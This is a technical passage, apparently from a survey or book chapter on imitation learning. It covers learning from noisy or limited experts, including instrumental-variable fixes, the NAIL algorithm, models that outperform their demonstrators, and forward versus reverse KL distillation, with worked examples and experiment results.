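The clone corrects half as strongly as the pilot, no matter how many flights the dataset contains. In the same wind, its position has twice the variance of the pilot's. Yet its imitation loss is lower than that of the policy the pilot was trying to follow. With $k = 0.5$, the clone's squared error on the recordings is $1.75\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for that policy.

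The remedy comes from econometrics, where it is called instrumental variable regression. The previous state $s_{t-1}$ was already fixed when the gust $u_{t-1}$ arrived, so it is independent of the noise in $a_t$, but it still helps predict $s_t$. In the drone example, the ratio $\mathrm{Cov}(a_t, s_{t-1})/\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, s_{t-1})$ is exactly $-k$. For neural networks, Swamy and colleagues turn this idea into a game:

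$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[2\,(a_t - \pi(s_t))\,f(s_{t-1}) - f(s_{t-1})^2\big].$$

The function $f$ is trained to predict the policy's errors from the previous state, and the policy is trained until $f$ can no longer predict them. This version needs only recordings. A second version uses a simulator to generate new samples of the current state from the previous state. Both versions compared favorably with plain behavioral cloning on simulated control tasks.

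The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and dies out after a limited number of steps. If gusts last longer, the learner must use an earlier state, which predicts the present state less well. Swamy and colleagues also suggest that this kind of noise is one reason cloned policies repeat their last action, along with the copying discussed in the previous section.

### Fitting the noise itself

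Training error can fall below the noise level, but only if the policy reproduces the particular errors in its recordings. Consider a policy that averages the recorded actions from the $k$ most similar recorded states. Suppose the intended action is the same in all of these states, and the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Then the policy's squared error is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)}_{\text{on its training data}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\right)}_{\text{on fresh demonstrations}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2/k}_{\text{against the intended action}}.$$

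With $k = 1$, the policy copies a single recording. Its training error is zero, but it is as far from the intended action as the expert was, and its held-out error is twice the floor. With $k = 10$, the training error rises to $0.9\sigma^2$ while the error against the intended action falls to $0.1\sigma^2$. Reducing the training error below $\sigma^2$ therefore increases the error against the intended action by the same amount.

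If recordings of an action have a bias $b$ and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ recordings has an expected squared error of $b^2 + \sigma^2/k$. Averaging more recordings shrinks only the second term. Error on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the bias, because those demonstrations have the same bias.

### When one slip spoils the rest of the demonstration

Occasional wrong actions are easy to outvote in a state that appears in many recordings. In a long task, though, a slip can also prevent the expert from reaching the states that the learner needs to see. Sriraman and colleagues study how much this can cost. Their expert follows

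$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s),$$

and the learner must match the return of the clean expert $\pi^*$, which it never observes. They measure the learner's error by the squared Hellinger distance $D_{\mathrm{H}^2}$ between the episodes that the two policies produce. It is 0 if the distributions over episodes are identical and 1 if they have no episode in common. For a deterministic clean expert, the loss in return is at most a constant times this distance, multiplied by the largest possible return.

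Plain cloning would learn the noisy policy. If the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, it can do better by adding the noise to every candidate policy, choosing the candidate whose noisy version best fits the $n$ demonstrations, and then acting without the noise. Sriraman and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{H}^2}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \lesssim (1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

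The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The noise is at most $\kappa$ times as likely to pick an action as any candidate policy that uses that action, and $\kappa = 1$ if all the candidates are deterministic. When $\eta = 0$, the bound does not depend on the horizon. A later section covers this result for clean experts.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of demonstrations that this guarantee requires grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. This factor is about 190 for $\eta = 0.05$ and $H = 100$. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 lowers it to 2.8, while keeping $\eta = 0.05$ and increasing $H$ to 500 raises it to about 150 billion. The factor depends roughly on $\eta H$, the expected number of corrupted steps in an episode. In the worst case, only demonstrations with no corrupted steps are useful, and each demonstration has probability $(1-\eta)^H$ of being one of these, which is 1 in 169 for $\eta = 0.05$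 and $H = 100$.

The proof that some tasks really are this hard uses a chain of $H$ states. One action leads to the next state in the chain, and any other leads to a dead end where nothing further can be learned. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except in the last state, and the noise in every earlier state always picks a wrong action. Without noise, a single demonstration would distinguish the candidates. With noise, a demonstration reaches the last state with probability $(1-\eta)^{H-1}$, and even there the action may be corrupted. A variant of this construction shows that any method that learns only from recordings needs at least about

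$$\frac{\eta\,\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+1}\,\varepsilon}$$

demonstrations to reach a small enough error $\varepsilon$. The exponents of the two results differ by one, so the exponential growth is real and not a weakness of the proof.

### Asking the noisy expert along the way

If the learner instead acts for itself and asks the same noisy expert what it would do in each state, a corrupted answer gives a wrong label in one state but does not alter the course of the episode. In the chain, a learner that knows the way to the last state gets there every time, and a handful of noisy answers there is enough for the correct ones to outnumber the mistakes.

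Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, NAIL, keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In each of $n$ rounds it does the following:

1. It acts in the environment with a policy drawn according to the weights.
2. It asks the noisy expert for an action in every state visited.
3. It raises the weights of candidates whose noisy versions make those answers likely.

At the end it returns the weighted mixture from a randomly chosen round. Its expected error is at most of order

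$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

so it needs about $H^2 \log|\Pi| / \big((1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ rounds. This is polynomial in $H$, but it isn't automatically the smaller number. For $H = 100$ and $\eta = 0.05$, $H^2$ is already 10,000, and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is also worse than in the offline bound for deterministic experts. The advantage of this guarantee appears with longer episodes or more noise.

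A stronger result holds if the clean expert is deterministic. A variant that always takes the most likely action of its current mixture then needs to know neither $\eta$ nor $\nu$. It requires an upper limit $\alpha$ on the noise level that satisfies $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$, the same condition under which the most likely recorded action is the intended one. Its expected error is at most of order

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\, n},$$

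with no dependence on the horizon. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.1$, noise multiplies the required number of rounds by only about 1.1, compared with 190 in the offline bound (ignoring the hidden constants).

How far this applies to ordinary tasks depends on what follows a mistake. In the chain, a mistake is irreversible, the decisive choice comes at the end, and nothing learned earlier helps with it. A driver who swerves and then returns to the lane shows how to recover and continues to give useful demonstrations. If a task uses the same rule throughout, the early steps of every demonstration also teach what the late steps require. The upper bound still applies to such tasks, but they can need far less data than that.

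### Modular addition and math problems

The paper's experiments test the harsh case. In one, a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes each running sum. The researchers first trained a clean expert to nearly perfect accuracy. They then replaced each of its digits with a random one with probability 0.2, and made every digit after the first wrong one random. Only about 0.29% of the demonstrations, or roughly 8,800 of the 3 million used for training, contain no wrong digit.

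They compared cloning with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher gives feedback on each token. The standard form samples the student's tokens. The form based on NAIL always takes the student's most likely token when it writes the text on which the teacher comments. (These practical versions used gradient descent and left out the weights over candidate policies.)

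With the clean expert, cloning learned fastest. With the noisy expert, cloning and standard distillation learned nothing, while both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy. Teacher feedback on the student's own text was therefore not enough. When the student sampled its tokens, it made errors, and the teacher's feedback after those errors was random. In a further test, a little randomness in how the student generated text did no harm, but more randomness substantially reduced performance.

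Sriraman and colleagues also varied the length of the sums from 3 to 31 numbers and the noise from 0 to 0.2. Cloning failed mainly when most demonstrations contained an error. In some intermediate settings, the learner did better or learned faster with a little noise than with clean data. They relate this to earlier findings that noise can expose a learner to situations outside the expert's usual path.

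A more natural task used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was Gemma3-1B-IT and the student was the smaller Gemma3-270M-IT, which solved 9.09% of the problems before training. The student trained on 400,000 prompts from TinyGSM, a set of similar problems, and was tested on GSM8K. The teacher solved 59.89% at sampling temperature 1, the "clean" setting, and none at temperature 4, the noisy setting.

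With the clean teacher, all the distillation methods beat cloning by a wide margin, and the best reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning left the student below its starting point and standard distillation failed. According to the main text, only the NAIL version that scores the student's tokens by the probability the teacher gives them remained effective. In the appendix, however, the other version, which trains on single tokens sampled from the teacher, also improved on 9.09%.

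This teacher still provides useful information despite its score of zero. A high temperature flattens the probabilities but does not change their order, so the token the teacher ranks highest after any text is the same at temperature 4 as at temperature 1. The version that uses the teacher's probabilities gets this ranking directly instead of estimating it from very noisy samples, which may explain why it did better. The clean-teacher result probably has a different cause. The student is much smaller than the teacher and may be unable to represent the teacher's policy, which the next section discusses.

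### Imitators that outperform their experts

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues learned offline from recordings full of blunders, and two of the three played better than anyone in their training data when they took the most likely move. This need not contradict the argument above, because surpassing a noisy expert is easier than matching a clean one. Mistakes also do less harm in chess than in the chain, because a game goes on after most blunders and the recordings include reasonable moves by both players in the positions that follow.

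To find where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. They used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this estimate by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

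They also measured how much the players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500, the group that the model failed to surpass. This supports their explanation that voting helps only when players disagree, but there are only three datasets, and the measure covers mostly openings and endgames because most other positions occur only once.

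*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests the same mechanism with invented facts, so that the researchers can control what each expert knows. Each simulated expert believes the truth about a fact with a fixed probability and otherwise believes a random alternative of the same type, such as a wrong country. A language model trained on text from 100 experts who each believed the truth about 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was correct about as often as a single expert. A vote can succeed here because about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 scatter over many wrong answers.

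The same paper describes another way to beat the experts, which can work even when they share misconceptions: people may write more about what they know. Let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be the shares of the data on input $x$ that come from experts $a$ and $b$, and let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be their expected rewards. A clone that samples from the mixture earns

$$g_a r_a + g_b r_b = \frac{r_a + r_b}{2} + \frac{(g_a - g_b)(r_a - r_b)}{2}.$$

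The clone can beat both experts only if the last term is positive on average, which requires each expert to contribute more data where that expert is better. If the term is large enough, the clone beats the better expert even without a low temperature. The earlier result that a sampling clone never beats its best expert assumed that all experts contribute equally on every input. For a robot dataset, this is a reason to have each operator record the tasks that operator does best, instead of having every operator record every task.

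### Methods for imperfect demonstrations

D-REX, a 2019 method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, uses noise deliberately. It clones the demonstrations, runs the clone with increasing proportions of random actions, and ranks the resulting trajectories on the assumption that more noise means worse behavior. It then learns a reward function from this ranking, extrapolates it beyond the demonstrations, and optimizes it by reinforcement learning. The resulting policy can outperform the demonstrator, but the method has to run policies in the environment.

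In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) studied the dataset rather than the algorithm. They described a dataset's quality by two properties: how far the learned policy's actions diverge from the expert's, and how random the transitions between states are. They found that covering a wider variety of states does not always make the data better.

Other methods work offline by changing how much each recorded action counts. BCND trains in rounds and weights each recorded action by the probability the previous round's policy gave it. With unlimited data and a flexible policy class, the first round learns $p(a \mid s)$ and round $k$ learns a policy proportional to $p(a \mid s)^k$, which is the same as sampling the first round's policy at temperature $1/k$. BCND therefore works and fails in the same cases as taking the most likely action.

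Multiplying the loss in a state by a constant does not change which policy is best in that state, so weighting by state can help only when data or network capacity is limited. Weighting by demonstrator can do more, because it changes the mixture of demonstrators' behavior that the policy imitates.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the learner alter the recorded actions. For each recorded action $a$, their method, Counter-BC, considers a set $C$ of all actions within a distance $\Delta$ that the person might have meant. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy restricted to this set and rescaled. The loss for one recording simplifies to

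$$\mathrm{entropy}(\hat\pi) - \log \pi(C \mid s).$$

The second term pushes the policy to stay within $\Delta$ of what the person did, and the first pushes it to commit to one nearby action. Since a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, the policy settles on a smooth path through the noisy recordings. With $\Delta = 0$, the method reduces to ordinary cloning. If $\Delta$ is very large, any consistent behavior is acceptable, even if it is useless.

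The Counter-BC experiments covered driving through an intersection, balancing a pole, a racing game with image inputs, and moving a can with a simulated robot arm. The first three tasks used demonstrations from 20 people and artificial ones with uniform noise, Gaussian noise or occasional random actions. The can task used an existing dataset from six operators of varying skill. Averaged over 50 runs, Counter-BC earned significantly more reward than ordinary cloning, cloning with memory, BCND and a state-weighted method. BCND sometimes won when the noise consisted of occasional random actions, as expected from its connection to the most likely action.

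With clean demonstrations, all the methods performed about equally, and Counter-BC's advantage generally grew with the noise. In the racing game, however, every method trained on 400 recorded steps fell to about chance level at the highest noise. When a real robot arm was trained to play air hockey from the same 20 people's demonstrations, the Counter-BC clones hit the puck more often and moved less between hits than clones trained with the alternatives.

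A better target probably doesn't explain these gains in every case. Under uniform or Gaussian noise, ordinary cloning already converges to a policy whose mean is the intended action. Counter-BC may reach that mean with less data, which would help here because most of the datasets were small. Its policies also have a narrower spread. If the ordinary clones sampled their actions during the tests, they reproduced some of the noise they had learned, and using the mean action instead might have closed part of the gap without extra training. Counter-BC took about five times as long to train as ordinary cloning.

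Sagheb and Losey recommend setting $\Delta$ between 0.2 and 0.5 when actions are scaled to a unit sphere, with larger values for less skilled teachers. If $\Delta$ is much larger than the actual errors, performance can fall below that of ordinary cloning, and one cannot tell from the recordings alone how large the errors are. The method also does not remove a consistent bias. A policy that copies a constant offset exactly is decisive and stays within $\Delta$ of every recorded action, so it already has the lowest possible loss.

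## Policy classes that cannot represent the expert

The analysis so far assumed that the imitator could represent any behavior its observations allowed. Real networks are more limited. Some can output only one action where the expert alternates between two, and others are too small to compute what the expert computes. These limits cause the class error from the earlier split, which is the smallest fitting error that any policy in $\Pi$ achieves. When it is positive, the trained policy must get some of the expert's behavior wrong, and which part depends on the loss function, not the reward.

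### Averaging two routes

Suppose operators pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and on the right (+1) equally often, with a hand tremor of standard deviation 0.1, and the obstacle fills the space between −0.5 and 0.5. A network with a single output, trained on squared error, learns the average, 0, and hits the obstacle every time. Its squared error is 1.01, lower than the 2.01 of a policy that always outputs +1 and never crashes.

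A bigger network would not help, because the average is the best single output under squared error at any size. The policy needs a way to represent more than one route. Diffusion and flow-matching policies have one, but they can still average the routes. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, *IMLE Policy* (2025) reports that a flow-matching policy produced averaged paths although the demonstrations at the center split evenly between left and right. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to the smoothness of the function that turns random noise into an action. A smooth function turns similar noise into similar actions, so to cover two distant routes it must either change sharply between them or sometimes output actions in the gap, where no expert went.

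It is less clear how often this hurts real robots. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared generative policies on common benchmarks and found that their advantage did not come from representing several alternative actions. A simple two-step regression policy did about as well as flow matching.

In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layer of two large flow policies with one that outputs a single Gaussian. On 50 simulated household tasks, the success rate fell from 58.24% to 57.64% for one policy and from 23.08% to 21.92% for the other. When the new versions always used the mean for continuous movements, they succeeded 56.64% and 19.72% of the time. The original policies' action distributions were already close to Gaussian at most of the observations tested, so using the mean rarely meant averaging distinct actions.

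A policy with one Gaussian per decision can still take different routes in different episodes. A small random movement early on may put the robot slightly to the left, after which going left is the only sensible choice. Saied and colleagues saw their Gaussian policy move objects in different orders across successful runs from the same start.

Training can drop a route altogether, so none of this means that the human demonstrators agreed with each other. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), an ordinary diffusion policy took the less common route in 2.40% of its block-pushing runs. A change in training raised this to 35.00%, while success on the simulated two-route tasks stayed about the same. On two tasks with four demonstrated ways of acting, the ordinary policy lost some of them but succeeded more often than the policy trained with the change (100.00% against 93.33%, and 86.67% against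 73.33%). Dropping a valid route increases the imitation loss but does not necessarily lower the return, whereas averaging two valid routes can lower the return drastically.

### A student too small for its teacher

In the previous section's math experiment, a language model with 270 million parameters learned from one with about a billion, and cloning did poorly even when the teacher was not noisy. The made-up example below shows how a student's limits could produce such a result.

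A teacher answers 99% of problems correctly. It writes a short solution 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time. The student can write in either style, but short solutions skip steps that it cannot do reliably, so its short solutions are correct 30% of the time and its long ones 90%. Suppose that training can change only $p$, the share of short solutions. Log loss is lowest when $p$ matches the teacher's 0.9, which gives the student a success rate of

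$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 36\%.$$

With $p = 0.01$ the imitator would succeed 89.4% of the time, but the part of its log loss due to the choice of style would rise from 0.33 to 4.15 nats. The imitator that minimizes loss is therefore far from the one that maximizes reward, and training on more solutions from the same teacher would not bring them closer.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether representability matters in practice. They trained a base model with reinforcement learning to create experts that the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, could certainly represent. On number puzzles and math problems, plain cloning of the expert's answers matched the expert, and letting the student write its own answers for the expert to score brought no further gain. Cloning fell well short when the demonstrations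 came from outside the model family, for example from the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Those demonstrations also differed in style, so the comparison does not establish that the student's capacity was the cause.

They also prove that a limited student can need far more data, even in tasks with a single decision. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy in the student's class, and let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that $\pi^\star$ gives to an answer and the probability that the expert gives to it. In the worst case, any method that learns from $N$ recorded answers loses at least about

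$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

in expected reward, even if both the expert and $\pi^\star$ are perfect. The proof uses an expert that nearly always gives a correct answer the student cannot produce. The correct answer within the student's reach appears in only one demonstration in $C$, and the other demonstrations don't help to find it.

### The closest policy may not be the best one

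When a student cannot match its expert, its distance from the expert is a poor measure of lost reward. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from it. Their success rates on competition math problems differed by 5.46 percentage points, but their distributions of answer length alone differed by about 30% in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

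A small example from the same paper shows the opposite problem. An action has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and earns a reward of 1 if $y \geq 0$. The expert's actions have mean $(-2, 2)$ and variance 1 in each coordinate. The student's actions have the same variance but their own mean.

- If the student's center must have $x = 0$, the closest center to the expert's is $(0, 2)$, which earns 0.977 on average.
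- If the center must have $x = y$, the closest is $(0, 0)$, which earns 0.5.

The second student could have earned 0.977 by choosing $(2, 2)$, but that center has a KL divergence of 8 nats from the expert instead of 4. Its restriction forces a compromise between the coordinate that doesn't affect reward and the one that does, while the first student's restriction affects only the former.

### The approximation factor

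Theorists usually don't know the reward, so they ask how close a learner comes to the best available imitation. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution of whole episodes under policy $\pi$, and let $D$ measure the difference between two such distributions. A typical guarantee has the form

$$D(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi_E}) \leq C_{\text{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D(P^\pi, P^{\pi_E}) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}(n).$$

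The last term vanishes as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. The learner may then do worse than the best policy in the class by up to the approximation factor $C_{\text{apx}}$. This factor makes no difference in the realizable case, where the minimum is zero.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the squared Hellinger distance for $D$. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss in return is at most of order $\sqrt{D}$. If the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, the guarantee limits the loss to roughly 0.01 with a factor of 1 and roughly 0.1 with a factor of 100.

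Cloning with log loss can have a very large factor. Consider a robot that makes 100 decisions per episode, with one episode in 1,000 taking place in fog. The expert is deterministic, and the class contains only two policies:

- Policy A copies the expert perfectly in clear weather, but in fog it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.01.
- Policy B takes the expert's first action with probability 0.65 in every episode and copies every later action perfectly.

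Policy A has an average log loss of $0.001 \times 100 \times \ln 100 = 0.461$ nats per episode, and policy B has $-\ln 0.65 = 0.431$. Cloning with unlimited data therefore returns policy B, which departs from the expert in 35% of episodes, even though policy A departs in only 0.1%. Log loss accumulates at every step of a ruined episode, although the episode can reduce the return only once. If the episodes had 10 steps, policy A's loss would be 0.046 and cloning would choose it.

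If policy A gave a probability of zero to even one of the expert's actions in fog, its loss would be infinite at any horizon. For this reason, no finite factor holds for log loss in general. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain one by assuming that the expert never takes an action with more than $W$ times the imitator's probability. Cloning then has a factor of about

$$C_{\text{apx}} \approx \frac{H \log W}{\delta},$$

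where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The $1/\delta$ comes from bad luck in small datasets, where a single foggy episode can sink an otherwise good policy. The dependence on $H \log W$ remains even with unlimited data.

### Estimators that tolerate a wrong class

The remedy in theory is to limit how much one episode can count. The $\rho$-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, compares each policy $\pi$ with its strongest rival $\pi'$. Let $q_i(\pi)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the expert's actions in episode $i$. The estimator picks the policy with the smallest value of

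$$\max_{\pi'} \; \sum_{i} \frac{\sqrt{q_i(\pi')} - \sqrt{q_i(\pi)}}{\sqrt{q_i(\pi')} + \sqrt{q_i(\pi)}}.$$

Since each term lies between −1 and 1, no episode can outweigh all the others. In 1,000 episodes of the fog example, policy A loses about 1 point to policy B in the foggy episode and gains about 107 points in the rest, so it wins. The estimator has a constant approximation factor, independent of the horizon. However, it requires searching over pairs of policies and computing a product over all steps, which makes it impractical for large neural networks.

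Two cheaper changes keep most of ordinary cloning:

- Splitting the data into a few parts, cloning a policy from each of half the parts, and using the $\rho$-estimator on the remaining data to choose among these few policies removes the factor $1/\delta$.
- If a teacher model's probabilities are available, mixing a little of the teacher's policy into each candidate before computing its loss prevents infinite losses. It replaces the dependence on $W$ with a logarithm of $Hn$.

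Both still leave a factor that grows with $H$. The paper proves that this is unavoidable for a broad family of methods that fit each step using only the expert's behavior up to that step and their own earlier choices. The family includes log loss when each step has its own parameters, and even some interactive methods. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this result. In its hard example, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$, so for $H = 100$, even a hundred times that distance would be negligible. The fog example is a better reason to worry about log loss in particular, because the damage is large in that case.

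For a simple class of sequence models that are linear in fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every positive power of $H$. This doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. When there are only two possible tokens, learning blocks of $K$ tokens jointly reduces the factor to order $H/K$, but the computation grows exponentially with $K$.

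### Forward and reverse KL

The choice of distance also determines which mistakes incur only a small penalty. Cloning with log loss minimizes the forward KL divergence, $D(P^{\pi_E} \,\|\, P^\pi)$, which averages over what the expert does. It heavily penalizes giving little probability to something the expert does, so a limited policy spreads its probability over all of the expert's behaviors and the space between them. Reverse KL, $D(P^\pi \,\|\, P^{\pi_E})$, averages over what the imitator does. It penalizes actions that the expert would rarely take but adds no penalty for an expert route that the imitator never uses, so a limited policy can concentrate on behavior it can reproduce.

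For the obstacle, suppose the policy must be a single Gaussian:

| Policy | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Hits the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 38% |
| Right only: mean 1, variance 0.01 | 99.3 | 0.69 | almost never |

Forward KL favors the broad policy, while reverse KL favors the one that commits to a side. In the math example, if the teacher is correct 99% of the time in both styles, reverse KL is lowest when the student writes short solutions 43% of the time instead of 90%. This is because the student's short solutions are often wrong, and the teacher almost never writes wrong short solutions. The student's success rate rises from 36% to 64%, but the student could reach 90% by always writing long solutions.

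Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure cloning by the same forward KL that it minimizes. The forward KL between episodes is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each step:

$$D(P^{\pi_E} \,\|\, P^\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi_E}\big[D(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_h) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_h))\big].$$

Squared Hellinger distance has no exact identity of this kind, and converting between steps and episodes can introduce a factor of $H$. With forward KL, cloning has an approximation factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, whatever the horizon, but a larger estimation error. The estimation error instead grows linearly with $H$, though more demonstrations can reduce it. Xu and colleagues prove that this linear growth is also unavoidable.

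They call the factor of $H$ in the earlier work an artifact of the metric. That seems to overrate log loss if the concern is return. In the fog example, policy B is the closest to the expert in forward KL, so cloning has a factor of 1, yet the cloned robot still goes wrong in 35% of episodes. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the lost return by $\sqrt{D/2}$. This gives 0.46 for policy B and 0.48 for policy A, even though policy A cannot lose more than 0.001. The problem is now in the minimum divergence that the factor multiplies.

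### What reverse KL requires

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, work out the corresponding guarantee for reverse KL. Let $K_\pi$ be the sum of the reverse KL divergences at each step of an episode generated by $\pi$. They assume

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[K_\pi^2] \leq B\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[K_\pi],$$

which limits how much of the average divergence can come from rare episodes with enormous values. If the learner sees the teacher's full action probabilities, the best achievable estimation error is of order $B \log|\Pi|/n$, and any method that achieves it must have an approximation factor of order $B$ in the worst case. The horizon does not appear explicitly, but $B$ may itself grow in proportion to $H$.

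| Method | Distance | Approximation factor | Estimation error, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss with the data split | squared Hellinger | $H \log W$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |
| $\rho$-estimator | squared Hellinger | constant | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |
| Log loss, shared parameters | forward KL | $1 + \varepsilon$ | $H \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |
| Clipped reverse-KL methods | reverse KL | $B$ | $B \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |

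Standard distillation does not automatically achieve the reverse-KL guarantee, because it often scores a candidate student on text written by an earlier student. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step task in which a bad policy often visits a situation that a good policy would handle badly but almost never enters. The good policy scores worse on the bad policy's episodes, so training never switches to it. Their remedy gives less weight to situations the candidate would rarely reach and caps the loss from any one episode.

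They also find that the student can train on text written by the teacher instead of its own and get the same guarantee, provided the losses are suitably capped and the text comes with the teacher's full probabilities. This is consistent with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, because their offline learner sees only sampled answers and their bound concerns reward rather than divergence.

Reverse KL requires the expert's action probabilities, which are available when the expert is a language model but not when it is a person steering a robot. If the expert is deterministic, reverse KL is infinite for any policy that ever takes a different action.

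Even with a suitable teacher, low reverse KL does not guarantee high reward, since the student centered at $(0, 0)$ also had the lowest reverse KL in its class. Zhang and colleagues show that it is sufficient for success if, among students that score well with the teacher, the teacher's preferences about anything other than reward do not favor a student with low reward. For example, a preference for brevity does no harm if every good student has to write at length. In their experiments, the same student improved from 25.0% to 32.8% on competition math with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 27.1% with another of the same size.

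### Finding out which mistakes are costly

An imitator that can act in the environment can learn which of its unavoidable mistakes matter. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study when this is possible without an enormous number of trials. It is not possible in general, because in one construction they cite, finding a good policy takes about as many queries as there are policies in the class, up to $2^H$, even if the expert answers questions.

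Their way around this is a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$: the extra reward, under reward function $r$, from taking $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E,\; a \sim \pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big] \Big).$$

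Here $\rho_E$ is the distribution of states in the demonstrations, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of possible reward functions. The first term is the largest improvement possible with any choice of actions, and the second is the largest possible with a policy in the class. The outer maximum is over all of $\mathcal{R}$ because the true reward function is unknown.

Completeness, unlike realizability, does not require the imitator to copy the expert's actions. A class containing every deterministic policy has a completeness error of zero, because choosing one best action in each state is always enough for optimal performance. Such a class cannot represent an expert who alternates between two routes, but it can perform as well as that expert.

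The proposed algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. It learns a reward function that distinguishes the expert's behavior from the imitator's, and then improves the imitator on that reward by reinforcement learning. To avoid searching the whole environment, it starts practice episodes from chosen states, such as those in the demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations and $m$ rounds, the average of its policies satisfies

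$$J(\pi_E) - J(\bar\pi) \leq H \epsilon_\Pi + H^2 \epsilon_{\text{opt}} + H \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{m}}.$$

More training reduces the last two terms but not the first, which depends on the policy class. The first term grows only linearly with the horizon $H$ if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays bounded. In the worst case, $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$, which makes the guarantee uninformative.

Starting from the expert's states can waste effort if the imitator cannot reach them. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend also starting from states that a good policy within the imitator's abilities would visit. These states might come from recordings of a less skilled robot with the same body.

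They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's path for the imitator, which had to find a different route. Across 10 random seeds, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In another version, the imitator had too little time to reach the second half of the maze, and better starting states sped up learning across 5 seeds. In further experiments, the expert and imitator had different limb lengths and joint ranges. The imitator again learned faster when episodes started from states its own body could reach than when every episode started from the usual initial state. Behavioral cloning did poorly throughout.

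These tests favored GUITAR because the extra starting states came from the best policy the imitator could have learned, which nobody has before solving the task. The paper examines weaker data in an appendix. The theory also does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, so it can be too optimistic for tasks such as walking along a cliff.

### What a larger network can fix

Adding parameters helps when a network is too small to compute the expert's policy from its inputs. It does not help a single-output policy trained on squared error choose between two routes, which requires a different output or loss. It also does not help a robot whose arm is too short to repeat the expert's movement.

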